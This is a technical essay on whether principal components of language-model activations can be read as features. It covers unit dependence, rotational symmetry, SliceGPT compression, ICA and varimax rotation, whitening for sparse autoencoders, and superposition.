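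In the oceanography lecture notes *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, Gille advises students to treat components with nearly equal variance as a coupled pair, which may well be meaningful as a pair. Quadrelli and colleagues warn against cutting off the list of components in the middle of such a group, because the subspace would then also depend on noise. Both pieces of advice apply to language models. If there is a clear gap in variance after PC10, claims about the span of PC1 to PC10 can be reliable even when claims about PC6 are not. Naming axes within that span requires a criterion other than variance for choosing them, and statisticians often rotate components for this purpose.

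### Changing the units

Unlimited text would remove the sampling noise, but the components would still depend on how we measure length. Consider a covariance matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). PC1 points at 45 degrees and accounts for 75% of the variance. Doubling the second coordinate changes the rows to (1, 1) and (1, 4), and PC1 then points at about 73 degrees and accounts for 86%. The same doubling moves the old PC1 from (1, 1) to (1, 2), which points at about 63 degrees. The old and new components are therefore different directions in the data and can rank tokens differently, even though only the units changed.

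PCA also uses each component both to read off a score and to rebuild the activation. Yao and colleagues stress that a change of coordinates affects directions for reading and directions for adding differently. In the example, the displacement (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), but getting the same scores as before requires dot products with (1, 0.5). One vector can serve both purposes only if the change of coordinates is a rotation.

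Whitening, the extreme case, rescales the data until every direction has variance 1. All the eigenvalues are then equal, so there are no distinct components left. Stretching the whitened data along any direction makes that direction PC1, so if the covariance matrix has full rank, a suitable choice of units can turn any direction into PC1. The value of a PCA result therefore depends on how well the choice of units is justified.

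### What a transformer leaves free

A transformer seems to give no reason to prefer one basis of the residual stream over another, because the matrices around the stream can absorb a rotation. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that the same reasoning seems to cover any invertible linear map, including stretches. If nothing else distinguished one basis from another, PCA on the residual stream would mean very little.

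However, transformers also normalise the stream before passing it to each block. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides each activation by its length (up to a constant) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. One can move the learned scales into the next weight matrix, which leaves only the division. A rotation does not change an activation's length, so rotating before this division gives the same result as rotating after it, as *QuaRot* (2024) argues.

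Stretching an activation before normalising it, then undoing the stretch, changes the result. Normalising (3, 4) gives (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the second coordinate first, normalising, and then halving that coordinate gives (0.35, 0.47), which is 0.59 times the correct result. For the activation (4, 3), the same procedure gives 0.69 times the correct result. Because the factor varies from token to token, no fixed weight matrix can correct it.

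*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves the positive half of this for any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and any transformer that uses RMSNorm.

Rotating the activations does not change PCA scores. If a rotation Q turns every activation x into Qx, each component e becomes Qe, and the score (Qe) · (Qx) equals e · x. Yao and colleagues list the leading principal subspace among the quantities that are preserved by rotations and uniform scaling but not by general linear maps. The normalisation allows only these same changes, since doubling the whole stream also makes no difference to it. The model divides by the ordinary Euclidean length of the residual stream, which is a good reason to use that length there.

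Unlike RMSNorm, the older LayerNorm subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates before dividing. This removes the activation's component along the vector of all ones, so stretching the residual stream along that vector would affect PCA on the raw stream but not the model's output. Subtracting the average of each activation's coordinates before running PCA fixes this. Ashkboos and colleagues do the equivalent when they convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the preceding weight matrices.

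The argument also applies only to the residual stream. An attention head takes the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Doubling one coordinate of every key and halving the same coordinate of every query leaves all the dot products unchanged, but it changes the principal components of the keys. Many models use RoPE, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Yao and colleagues show that each pair can still be rescaled by its own factor without changing the dot products. They conclude that the principal components of keys or queries describe one particular set of weights, not the function the model computes.

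### SliceGPT

Ashkboos and colleagues used the rotational freedom to compress models. They run PCA at each layer, rotate the stream so that its coordinates are the principal components, and delete the lowest-variance coordinates along with the matching rows and columns of the weights. Removing a quarter of the dimensions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.32 to 4.60 for LLaMA-2 70B and from 9.33 to 9.68 for OPT 66B. Deleting a few columns with the smallest norm, without rotating first, raised perplexity into the thousands.

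This is evidence about the subspace, not about the individual components as features. Rotating the axes that remain after the cut would give an equivalent compressed model, by the same theorem that makes the method possible. A SliceGPT model would therefore perform just as well if each remaining coordinate were a random mixture of the retained principal components.

Ashkboos and colleagues first planned to use a single rotation for the whole network, but found that the activations at different blocks were not aligned. They instead used a separate PCA for each block and an extra matrix to translate between them. PC5 at one layer may therefore have nothing to do with PC5 at the next, even though both layers share a residual stream.

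### Inner products based on the output

Euclidean length is the natural choice if one looks only at the architecture, but the trained weights suggest others. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, studied the end of the model, after the last normalisation. The model there has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability that a word comes next is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Replacing every γ by Aγ and every λ by (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training cannot single out an inner product here.

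Park and colleagues propose using meaning to choose the inner product. They want concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, to be perpendicular, and they call an inner product with this property causal. Under some further assumptions, one causal inner product of two vectors u and v in the space of word vectors is uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors with every word in the vocabulary weighted equally. There are others, because the derivation leaves one free positive number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing them.

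They tested it on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, and many of the exceptions were related concepts, such as different verb forms. They also converted the male-to-female direction into a direction for λ and added it to the model's state. This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not make "King" more likely relative to "king".

Under the causal inner product, the word vectors would have no distinct principal components, because it amounts to whitening them. The squared length of the vector λ would become λᵀCov(γ)λ, the variance of the raw scores λ · γ across the vocabulary. PCA would then rank directions by how much they spread the scores of different words apart, which is closer to what interpretability researchers care about than Euclidean length is. But Park and colleagues do not deal with intermediate layers, where most interpretability work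 takes place.

There is also reason to doubt that perpendicular concepts are evidence for this inner product. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* repeats a follow-up paper's experiments with other categories. After whitening, words for joy looked unrelated to sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random objects were also perpendicular, as were real categories in an untrained model with random word vectors. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular in the model's 2,048 dimensions, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The result with "king" and "queen" is better evidence, because near-perpendicularity alone would not produce it.

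In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each direction at intermediate layers. They use this alongside the covariance to decide which directions to delete. If all directions were equally sensitive, their criterion would reduce to SliceGPT's. In practice it selects a different subspace that better preserves the output. With 30% of the dimensions removed from Llama 3.2 3B, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.94, compared with 1.58 for SliceGPT. Euclidean length therefore need not be the best measure of what matters to the output, even though the architecture permits it.

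### Coordinates that stand out

The rotation argument implies that a model could use any axes, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that the axes of a trained model with 200 million parameters were not arbitrary. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would be spread across the coordinates and contribute only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its size to each.

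They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. Across the coordinates of an activation it was far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3. The loss barely changed when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes and rotated the trained model's weights at random, so the model's performance did not depend on its special axes. They suspected that these axes came from the optimiser, Adam, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

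Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same model of 12 million parameters twice. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. Stochastic gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result is strong evidence that Adam is the cause, at least in a model of this size.

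PCA does not depend on the choice of coordinate axes, so it remains valid when some axes are special. Special axes can still affect the result indirectly, because a coordinate with extreme values can have a very large variance and pull PC1 towards its axis. In that case, the optimiser may partly determine PC1's direction.

### Choosing the text and the mean

The covariance depends on both the model and the text used to compute it. Suppose the average activation on computer code differs from the average on prose by a vector of length 4. If a fraction p of the tokens is code and the rest is prose, this difference adds a variance of 16p(1 − p) along that vector. With half of the tokens from code, it adds 4, which may be enough to make the difference PC1. With 1% code, it adds about 0.16, and the difference may rank far lower or be mixed into other components. More text with the same proportions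 would reduce the sampling noise but would not show which proportions are right.

Ashkboos and colleagues compared two sources of text for PCA, WikiText-2, which comes from Wikipedia, and Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. After further training, the compressed models did much better on benchmark tasks with Alpaca. The researchers attributed this to Alpaca's similarity to the tasks. Since they used the same text for PCA and for the further training, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the components.

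Less visible choices, such as how to weight tokens, also affect the components. Thrash and colleagues average over the tokens of each text first and then over texts, so a token in a short text counts for more than one in a long text. Ashkboos and colleagues weight all tokens equally and run PCA after normalisation, which gives every activation the same length. Without this normalisation, tokens with longer activations have more influence. The first token of a text often has an unusually long activation, so leaving it out can change PC1.

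Neither of these two compression methods subtracts the mean activation μ over all tokens, so they take the eigenvectors of C + μμᵀ instead of C. In the earlier worked example, where the four tokens have mean (3, 4), PC1 points at 45 degrees with the mean subtracted. Without the subtraction it points at 52 degrees, less than one degree from the direction of the mean. Keeping the mean makes sense for compression, because the compressed model has to reproduce it too. But it makes the first component harder to interpret, since that component then mostly reflects what all tokens have in common instead of how they differ.

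## Uncorrelated is not the same as separate

PCA can return components that mix features even with unlimited text, well-justified units and a wide gap between eigenvalues. For example, two features in two dimensions might lie along f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. Each activation is af₁ + bf₂, where the strengths a and b are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1.

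The covariance matrix then has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). It maps (2, 1) to (3.2, 1.6) and (1, −2) to (0.4, −0.8), so the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. PC1 is (0.89, 0.45), proportional to the sum f₁ + f₂ = (1.6, 0.8). PC2 is (0.45, −0.89), proportional to the difference f₁ − f₂ = (0.4, −0.8).

| Strengths (a, b) | Activation | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.79 | 0.89 |
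| (0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.79 | −0.89 |
| (2, 2) | (3.2, 1.6) | 3.58 | 0 |

Quadrelli and colleagues' formula gives a typical error of about 0.4 degrees for these components with 10,000 independent samples, so they would easily pass the test of recurrence. But they fail the test of specificity because PC1 responds equally to both features. Adding PC1 to an activation also strengthens both features by the same amount.

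The scores are uncorrelated, as PCA guarantees, but they are not independent. PC1's score is 0.89(a + b) and PC2's is 0.45(a − b). If each feature is active on one token in a hundred, the two are rarely active together, so when PC1's score is not zero, PC2's is almost always about half as large, with a sign that depends on which feature is active. The positive and negative cases cancel, so the correlation is zero even though either score almost always determines the size of the other.

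The same happens at other angles. If c is the cosine of the angle between the features, multiplying the covariance matrix by f₁ + f₂ gives (1 + c)(f₁ + f₂), and multiplying it by f₁ − f₂ gives (1 − c)(f₁ − f₂). The eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. At c = 0 they are equal, and the true features are among the many valid pairs of axes. With any overlap they differ, and PCA returns the sum and the difference instead of the features. The gap between the eigenvalues is 2c, so the data determine these wrong axes more precisely as the overlap grows.

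Correlated strengths have the same effect as overlapping directions. If two perpendicular features have equal variance and their strengths have correlation ρ, the eigenvalues are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, and the components are again the sum and the difference of the two directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives both correlation and overlap as reasons why perpendicular axes may suit neural networks badly.

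Unequal variances help PCA somewhat. If a had variance 4 instead of 1 in the example, PC1 would lie only 7 degrees from f₁. PC2 has to be perpendicular to PC1, so it would lie 44 degrees from f₂. Even so, 89% of the variance of PC2's score would come from b, because PC2 is close to (0, 1), the perpendicular to f₁. That direction measures b without any interference from a, which f₂ does not. A component can therefore detect a feature fairly well even when it is a poor direction for adding that feature to an activation.

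A wide eigenvalue gap is therefore no evidence that a component is a single feature. Breaking a tie between eigenvalues gives us definite components, but these can still be mixtures of features, so ties are not the main obstacle to interpretation.

### The rotation problem

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1930s, when Louis Thurstone and others wanted to explain the results of many tests by a few underlying factors. If students take an exam with many questions, two dimensions may summarise their answers well, but a psychologist wants one axis for linguistic ability and another for mathematical ability, rather than two axes that each mix both.

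The covariance does not determine which axes are the feature directions. We can write the data as x = Fz, where the columns of F are the feature directions and z lists their strengths, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The covariance is then FFᵀ. For any rotation R, x also equals (FR)(Rᵀz). The new strengths Rᵀz are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and the covariance is still (FR)(FR)ᵀ = FFᵀ. In the example above, two independent features along PC1 and PC2, with variances 1.6 and 0.4, would produce the same covariance as f₁ and f₂. PCA would return PC1 and PC2 in either case, even though these are the wrong directions when the features are f₁ and f₂.

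In 1956, Anderson and Rubin showed that if the factors are Gaussian, all rotations fit the data equally well. Many statisticians concluded that individual factors could not mean anything, but analysts kept rotating them because the rotated factors were often easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, explain why rotation can work. By a theorem that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that stays the same under every rotation. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the data contain information about the right rotation that is missing from the covariance.

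Whitening the two scores in the example, by dividing each by its standard deviation, gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. These are the true strengths a and b rotated by 45 degrees, with one sign flipped. The features were 53 degrees apart in the original space, but whitening has made them perpendicular, so only the rotation remains to be found. Rohe and Zeng prove that, for a broad class of factor models, the whitened principal component scores are the whitened factors multiplied by an unknown rotation.

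### Varimax

Henry Kaiser published the most popular method for choosing the rotation, varimax, in 1958. It looks for axes on which a few values are large and most are near zero. If y stands for the values along an axis, varimax maximises the following quantity, summed over the axes:

mean of y⁴ − (mean of y²)²

For whitened scores, the mean of y² is 1, so only the fourth powers matter. Suppose a token has a = 2 and b = 0. Its scores on the principal components are 1.41 and 1.41, and their fourth powers add up to 8. On the axes for a and b, its scores are 2 and 0, and their fourth powers add up to 16. The squares add up to 4 either way, but the sum of the fourth powers is larger when all of the token's length lies along one axis.

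Analysts can apply varimax to the scores or to the loadings, which are the entries of the directions. For an exam, a direction with few large loadings involves only a few questions, so it is easy to name. The coordinates of a residual stream don't have meanings the way exam questions do, so it makes more sense to look for directions with large scores on few tokens.

Rohe and Zeng tried varimax on 300,000 *New York Times* articles, using a table that recorded which of about 100,000 words each article contained. When they plotted one leading principal component against another, the points formed long streaks radiating from the origin at an angle to the axes. After the rotation, the streaks lay along the axes. Thurstone had recommended looking for such streaks before interpreting any factor. If the points form a round cloud without streaks, the choice of axes may be arbitrary.

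Varimax finds the right rotation, given enough data, if the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable with a finite fourth moment meets the kurtosis condition if it equals zero more than 5/6 of the time (but not always). Sparse concepts such as Arabic script, which are absent from nearly all tokens, should easily meet this condition. Independence is more doubtful, because concepts in text tend to occur together.

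### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) addresses the same problem by looking for statistically independent coordinates. The usual algorithm whitens the data, then looks for the rotation that makes the scores as non-Gaussian as possible. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) explains this using the central limit theorem. Sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are good candidates for the independent components.

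If a and b in the example each have an excess kurtosis of 10, their whitened sum and difference each have an excess kurtosis of 5, the lowest value for any axis in the whitened plane. For two overlapping features of equal variance and equal positive excess kurtosis, PCA therefore selects the most Gaussian-looking pair of axes, whereas ICA selects the least Gaussian-looking pair.

The standard identifiability theorem for ICA requires the following:

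- the sources are independent
- at most one of them is Gaussian
- their directions are linearly independent, so there are no more sources than dimensions.

ICA still works with one Gaussian source because, once it has found all the others in the whitened space, only one perpendicular direction is left. Two Gaussian sources would form a round cloud in their plane, so the data could not determine their axes.

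Even when the theorem applies, it does not determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. Doubling f₁ and halving a gives the same activations, so researchers usually fix the scale by giving every source variance 1. They also have to choose how to rank the sources, because ICA does not rank them by variance as PCA does. However, ICA does not depend on the units. Whitening removes the effect of any invertible change of coordinates except for a rotation, and ICA then searches for the best rotation.

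### Comparing the two kinds of axes

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared PCA and ICA on 28 image filters they had built to respond to striped patterns. The filters differed in frequency, angle and phase (where the light and dark stripes fall). They collected the filters' activations, extracted components and generated images for points along each component. PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle, whether they extracted three components or six. ICA found all three properties in both cases.

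They then tested the first two layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, where earlier work had led them to expect seven properties. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA missed frequency and a green/red contrast in the first layer, and only the green/red contrast in the second.

Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed the angle because its components must be perpendicular. That is plausible, but the result does not cleanly test the theory. The angle of a stripe is not a strength that multiplies a fixed direction, so the ICA theorem does not predict that ICA would find it. The researchers also judged the images by eye, knowing which properties they were looking for, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

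Some of the earlier evidence for text comes from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Yamagiwa and colleagues took 300-dimensional embeddings, listed the five words with the highest values on each axis, and measured how clearly an unrelated word stood out from them. For instance, "hamster" should be easy to spot among "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os". A higher score on this test means that the top words on an axis are more closely related.

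| Axes | Word-intrusion score |
| --- | --- |
| ZCA (whitening without a further rotation) | 1.04 |
| PCA | 1.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

The ZCA, PCA and ICA versions of the embeddings are all whitened and differ only by a rotation. They have the same covariance and contain the same information, so the differences between their scores come only from the choice of axes. On the ICA axes, "ferrari" had high values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things.

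Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether the axes recur across languages. They applied ICA and PCA separately to English embeddings and to those of five other languages, matched the axes, and used them to look up translations. On one set of embeddings, the top match was correct for 19% of words with ICA and 1% with PCA. On another set, whose languages had been aligned beforehand, the figures were 43% and 2%. Randomly rotating and stretching each language's embeddings hardly changed ICA's results. Methods that learned from known translations reached 78–85% on the original embeddings, so the ICA axes correspond only in part, though far more than the PCA axes, which barely correspond at all.

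In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations per layer after scaling each one to length 1. Annotators examined 150 randomly chosen components, including some from the embedding layers. They found a usable label for 142 and were highly confident about 127. One GPT-2 component responded to the word "after", and another to video-game language. For each of the 127, a second annotator wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar ones that should not. This annotator fully supported 121 of the labels and partly supported the other six.

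The annotators did not label principal components or random directions in the same way, so these figures do not show that ICA is better than PCA. However, Liu and Han compared the two on sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news article, from only a few components. ICA consistently did better. Since PCA and ICA can describe the same space, this suggests that ICA concentrates information about a concept on fewer axes.

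ICA has its own difficulties. On raw activations, the standard algorithm converged in only two of GPT-2's 12 layers. Scaling the activations to length 1 raised this to eight, and a looser stopping rule raised it to ten. A preference for non-Gaussian directions also favors some kinds of content. Liu and Han found that the components with the highest kurtosis usually needed less context to become active (rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50). Ranking components by kurtosis would therefore put narrow patterns such as single words first, and a broad property such as the tone of a document could come late just because of its distribution.

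### Whitening before training a sparse autoencoder

Whitening can also help methods that do more than rotate the activations. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Gemma 2 2B, with and without PCA whitening. When whitening, they had the SAE encode the whitened activations, then converted its reconstruction back to the original scale before computing the error.

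They tested two types of SAE. ReLU SAEs have a penalty on the size of the feature values, as in Cunningham and colleagues' version, while Top-K SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest values. Besides single-feature sparse probing, they ran two tests that involve removing features. The first measured how well removing a few features eliminates an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. The second measured how well removing features affects one concept without affecting others.

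| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing accuracy | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of unwanted associations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selectivity of removal | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

For ReLU SAEs, all three interpretability measures improved significantly. For Top-K SAEs, only sparse probing did, and the small changes in the other two could be chance. The largest relative gain was 372%, in selectivity for ReLU SAEs, but it was from a value close to zero, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below ordinary Top-K SAEs. Whitening also reduced the variance explained by both types by about 5% in relative terms. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may make an SAE use part of its capacity on directions that contain mostly noise, because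 it gives them the same weight as the others.

This result suggests that differences in variance, which PCA uses to rank its axes, can make interpretable directions harder to find. It is not evidence that principal components are features, because whitening removes the variance differences that distinguish them. Rotating the whitened data further would make no difference in principle, since an SAE's directions can rotate with it.

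### PCA for the subspace, a rotation for the axes

A defender of PCA can reply that PCA only has to find the right subspace, and another method can choose the axes inside it. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) describes earlier work that used PCA to keep enough directions at each of two layers to retain 99% of the variance, then chose the axes in each subspace that correlated best with those of the other layer.

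In the two-feature example, no rotation of the original components can recover f₁ and f₂, because rotated axes remain perpendicular and the features are 53 degrees apart. Whitening first and then rotating by 45 degrees recovers both strengths, a and b. Converting back to the original space gives two sets of directions. The dot products with (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) give a and b, and adding multiples of f₁ and f₂ changes them. Liu and Han likewise use one set of directions to read each component and another to intervene on it.

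*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) applied a similar two-step method to Llama 2 7B. The inputs were the names of thousands of American places and of songs, films and books. A probe, given the true locations and release dates, found the properties of place and time that a linear function of the activations could best predict. These properties were defined only up to a rotation, and the unrotated ones were hard to name. After a varimax rotation, many of the 32 properties of place picked out individual US states, and the five properties of time separated the decades.

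This shows how much a rotation can help, but the subspace came from a probe with access to the answers, not from PCA. It is also unclear whether the model itself divides time into decades. Varimax selects for sparse axes, so it may cut a continuous range into pieces whether or not the model does, and the width of the pieces probably depends on how many properties the researcher keeps. Modell steered the model towards chosen release years by moving along a curve in a three-dimensional subspace, not by changing one rotated property, so the intervention is stronger evidence for the subspace than for the individual axes.

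PCA followed by a rotation can recover the true features only if the retained subspace contains them and their strengths are roughly independent and clearly non-Gaussian. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) studies a version that finds the axes one at a time, makes the same assumptions about the factors, and also requires that there be no more factors than dimensions.

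The rotation also needs a lot of data. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that for varimax the number of samples has to grow roughly with the square of the number of factors. Squaring the number of dimensions gives about 590,000 for Pythia-160M (768 dimensions) and 5.3 million for Gemma 2 2B (2,304 dimensions). These are only rough guides to the number of samples needed, because the theorem doesn't specify the constants. The guarantee also requires more samples as the factors get closer to Gaussian.

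More data would not help if the layer is in superposition, because whitening and rotating cannot produce more axes than there are dimensions.

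## More features than dimensions

If a layer with d dimensions represents more than d features, some of them must go without a principal component. The argument from superposition has three premises:

1. A layer of a language model represents more features than it has dimensions.
2. The features are sparse (each is active on few tokens), and their directions are not all perpendicular.
3. A set of perpendicular axes in d dimensions has at most d members.

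Therefore most features cannot have a principal component of their own.

Premise 3 follows from geometry. Premise 2 explains how premise 1 can be true. More than d directions have to overlap somewhere, but the overlap does little harm if the features involved are rarely active together. That leaves premise 1 to establish. Because the conclusion is about "most" features, it holds only if there are more than 2d of them, not just d + 1. The d components could represent 2d features if each had one feature at its positive end and an unrelated one at its negative end, but such components would fail the test of specificity.

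### Three features in a plane

The smallest symmetric example has three features in two dimensions. Their directions are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature is either on, with strength 1, or off, independently of the others. A feature that is on with probability p has variance p(1 − p).

If all three have the same variance v, the first coordinate has variance v(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.5v and the second has variance v(0 + 0.75 + 0.75) = 1.5v. The covariance between the coordinates is zero because the contributions from f₂ and f₃ cancel. The covariance matrix is therefore 1.5v times the identity, and every pair of perpendicular axes is a valid set of principal components.

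Now suppose f₁ is on for half of all tokens and each of the other two is on for a tenth. The variances are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.09, and the eigenvalues become 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.295 and 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.135. The components are now unique, with PC1 = (1, 0) and PC2 = (0, 1).

| Features on | Share of tokens | PC1 (mean not subtracted) | PC2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 40.5% | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ | 40.5% | 1 | 0 |
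| f₂ | 4.5% | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| f₃ | 4.5% | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 4.5% | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| f₁ and f₃ | 4.5% | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| f₂ and f₃ | 0.5% | −1 | 0 |
| all three | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

PC1 points exactly along f₁, but 15% of its variance comes from f₂ and f₃, which lower its score. PC2 responds equally strongly to f₂ and f₃ but in opposite directions, so neither feature has a component of its own.

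The activation still contains nearly all the information. A decoder can take its dot product with each of the three feature directions and call a feature "on" if the result exceeds 0.25. This rule is right for every row of the table except the last, so it fails on one token in 200. No decoder can distinguish the last row from a token with no features on, because both have the same activation. Shi and colleagues use the same triangle to show how a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes interference. When only f₂ is on, the dot product with f₁ is −0.5, and the ReLU turns it into 0.

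Without a threshold or a ReLU, the best linear readout of feature i explains a share vᵢfᵢᵀC⁻¹fᵢ of its variance, provided the features are uncorrelated. These shares sum to the trace of C⁻¹C, which is d, however many features there are. In the example, they are 0.85, 0.58 and 0.58, which sum to 2 apart from rounding. With ten features per dimension, the average share would be 10%.

### Even packing flattens the spectrum

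The tie in the equal-frequency case has a general explanation. Shi and colleagues show that for m unit directions in d dimensions, the squared dot products, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, come to at least m(m − d)/d. Directions reach this minimum, and so interfere least in total, exactly when the matrices fᵢfᵢᵀ sum to m/d times the identity. If the features are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance matrix is proportional to that sum, so all its eigenvalues are equal. PCA's axes are then arbitrary as well as mixed.

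Random directions come close to this arrangement. In a large space with ten random features per dimension, the largest eigenvalue is about 3.7 times the smallest. With a hundred per dimension, the ratio is only 1.5, and the average gap between neighbouring eigenvalues in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would be less than 0.02% of their size. By North's rule, bringing the sampling error below that gap would take about 66 million independent samples, and the resulting axes would still be mixtures of features.

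Real activations do not have a flat spectrum. For example, the variance of token embeddings is concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. Activations therefore cannot consist only of equal, uncorrelated and evenly packed features, though such features might account for the lower-ranked components.

### The toy models

The argument became prominent in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data. They knew the true features because they had made them up. Each was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed a list x of m features into d dimensions and tried to recover it:

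h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of biases. The loss was the squared error, weighted by an importance that the researchers assigned to each feature. For comparison, they trained a linear network, which had no ReLU.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data were. Elhage and colleagues compare this to learning the top principal components. The ReLU network did the same when the features were dense. As they became sparser, it also stored other features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. It arranged them first in opposite pairs and later in more complicated shapes. Five equally important sparse features in a plane formed a regular pentagon.

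Shi and colleagues show why sparsity matters with an example in which two on/off features share one number. Each feature is on independently with probability p. A ReLU decoder makes errors only when both are on, so the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing "off" for the other gives an error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.01, its error is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for storing one feature. Shi and colleagues also describe a simplified model in which features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, which varimax also requires. In that model, features that share dimensions therefore also affect statistics other than the covariance.

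Elhage and colleagues trained networks on six features in three correlated pairs, where the two features in a pair were always active together. When the features were very sparse, the network represented them as six directions in a hexagon. As they became denser, the two features in each pair, a and b, gradually merged into their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and the network lost the difference between them. In the densest case, the solution was equivalent to PCA. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition.

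These experiments confirmed the hypothesis that a network can learn superposition through ordinary training. They could not show whether language models do so, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise.

### How many features a layer could store

Recent theory shows that a layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of their directions, and linearly accessible if a dot product recovers each weight to within a small error. Suppose that at most k of the m features are active at once. By a classical result, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if any decoding method is allowed. For linear access, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log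 m dimensions are enough and that no arrangement can do much better.

Their construction uses directions chosen so that any two have a dot product below ε/k, which means the other active features can shift a reading by less than ε in total. Random directions meet this condition if there are enough dimensions. At a given k, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of m, the number of features, so doubling the width roughly squares the number of features the construction can hold.

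This is consistent with the budget of d for linear readouts because the two results measure error differently. A feature that is on for one token in a thousand has a variance of about 0.001. If its readout is wrong by 0.1 on every token, the squared error is 0.01, ten times the variance, so the readout explains none of the variance. But the readout is still close to 1 when the feature is on and close to 0 when it is off, so a threshold separates the two cases perfectly.

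The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many features are active at once. In a simple model, a million features have random directions in 2,304 dimensions, k of them are active at strength 1, and a feature counts as active if its reading exceeds 0.5. The interference in a reading is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation √(k/2304). This would produce one false alarm in about 25 tokens with 20 features active, and around 8,000 on every token with 100 active.

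The number of features a layer can handle also depends on its threshold. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses layers that compute conjunctions, meaning whether several features are all on. It finds a capacity exponential in d/k, but setting the bias to the midpoint can reduce the number of features the layer can handle from m to the fourth root of m, for example from a million to about 32.

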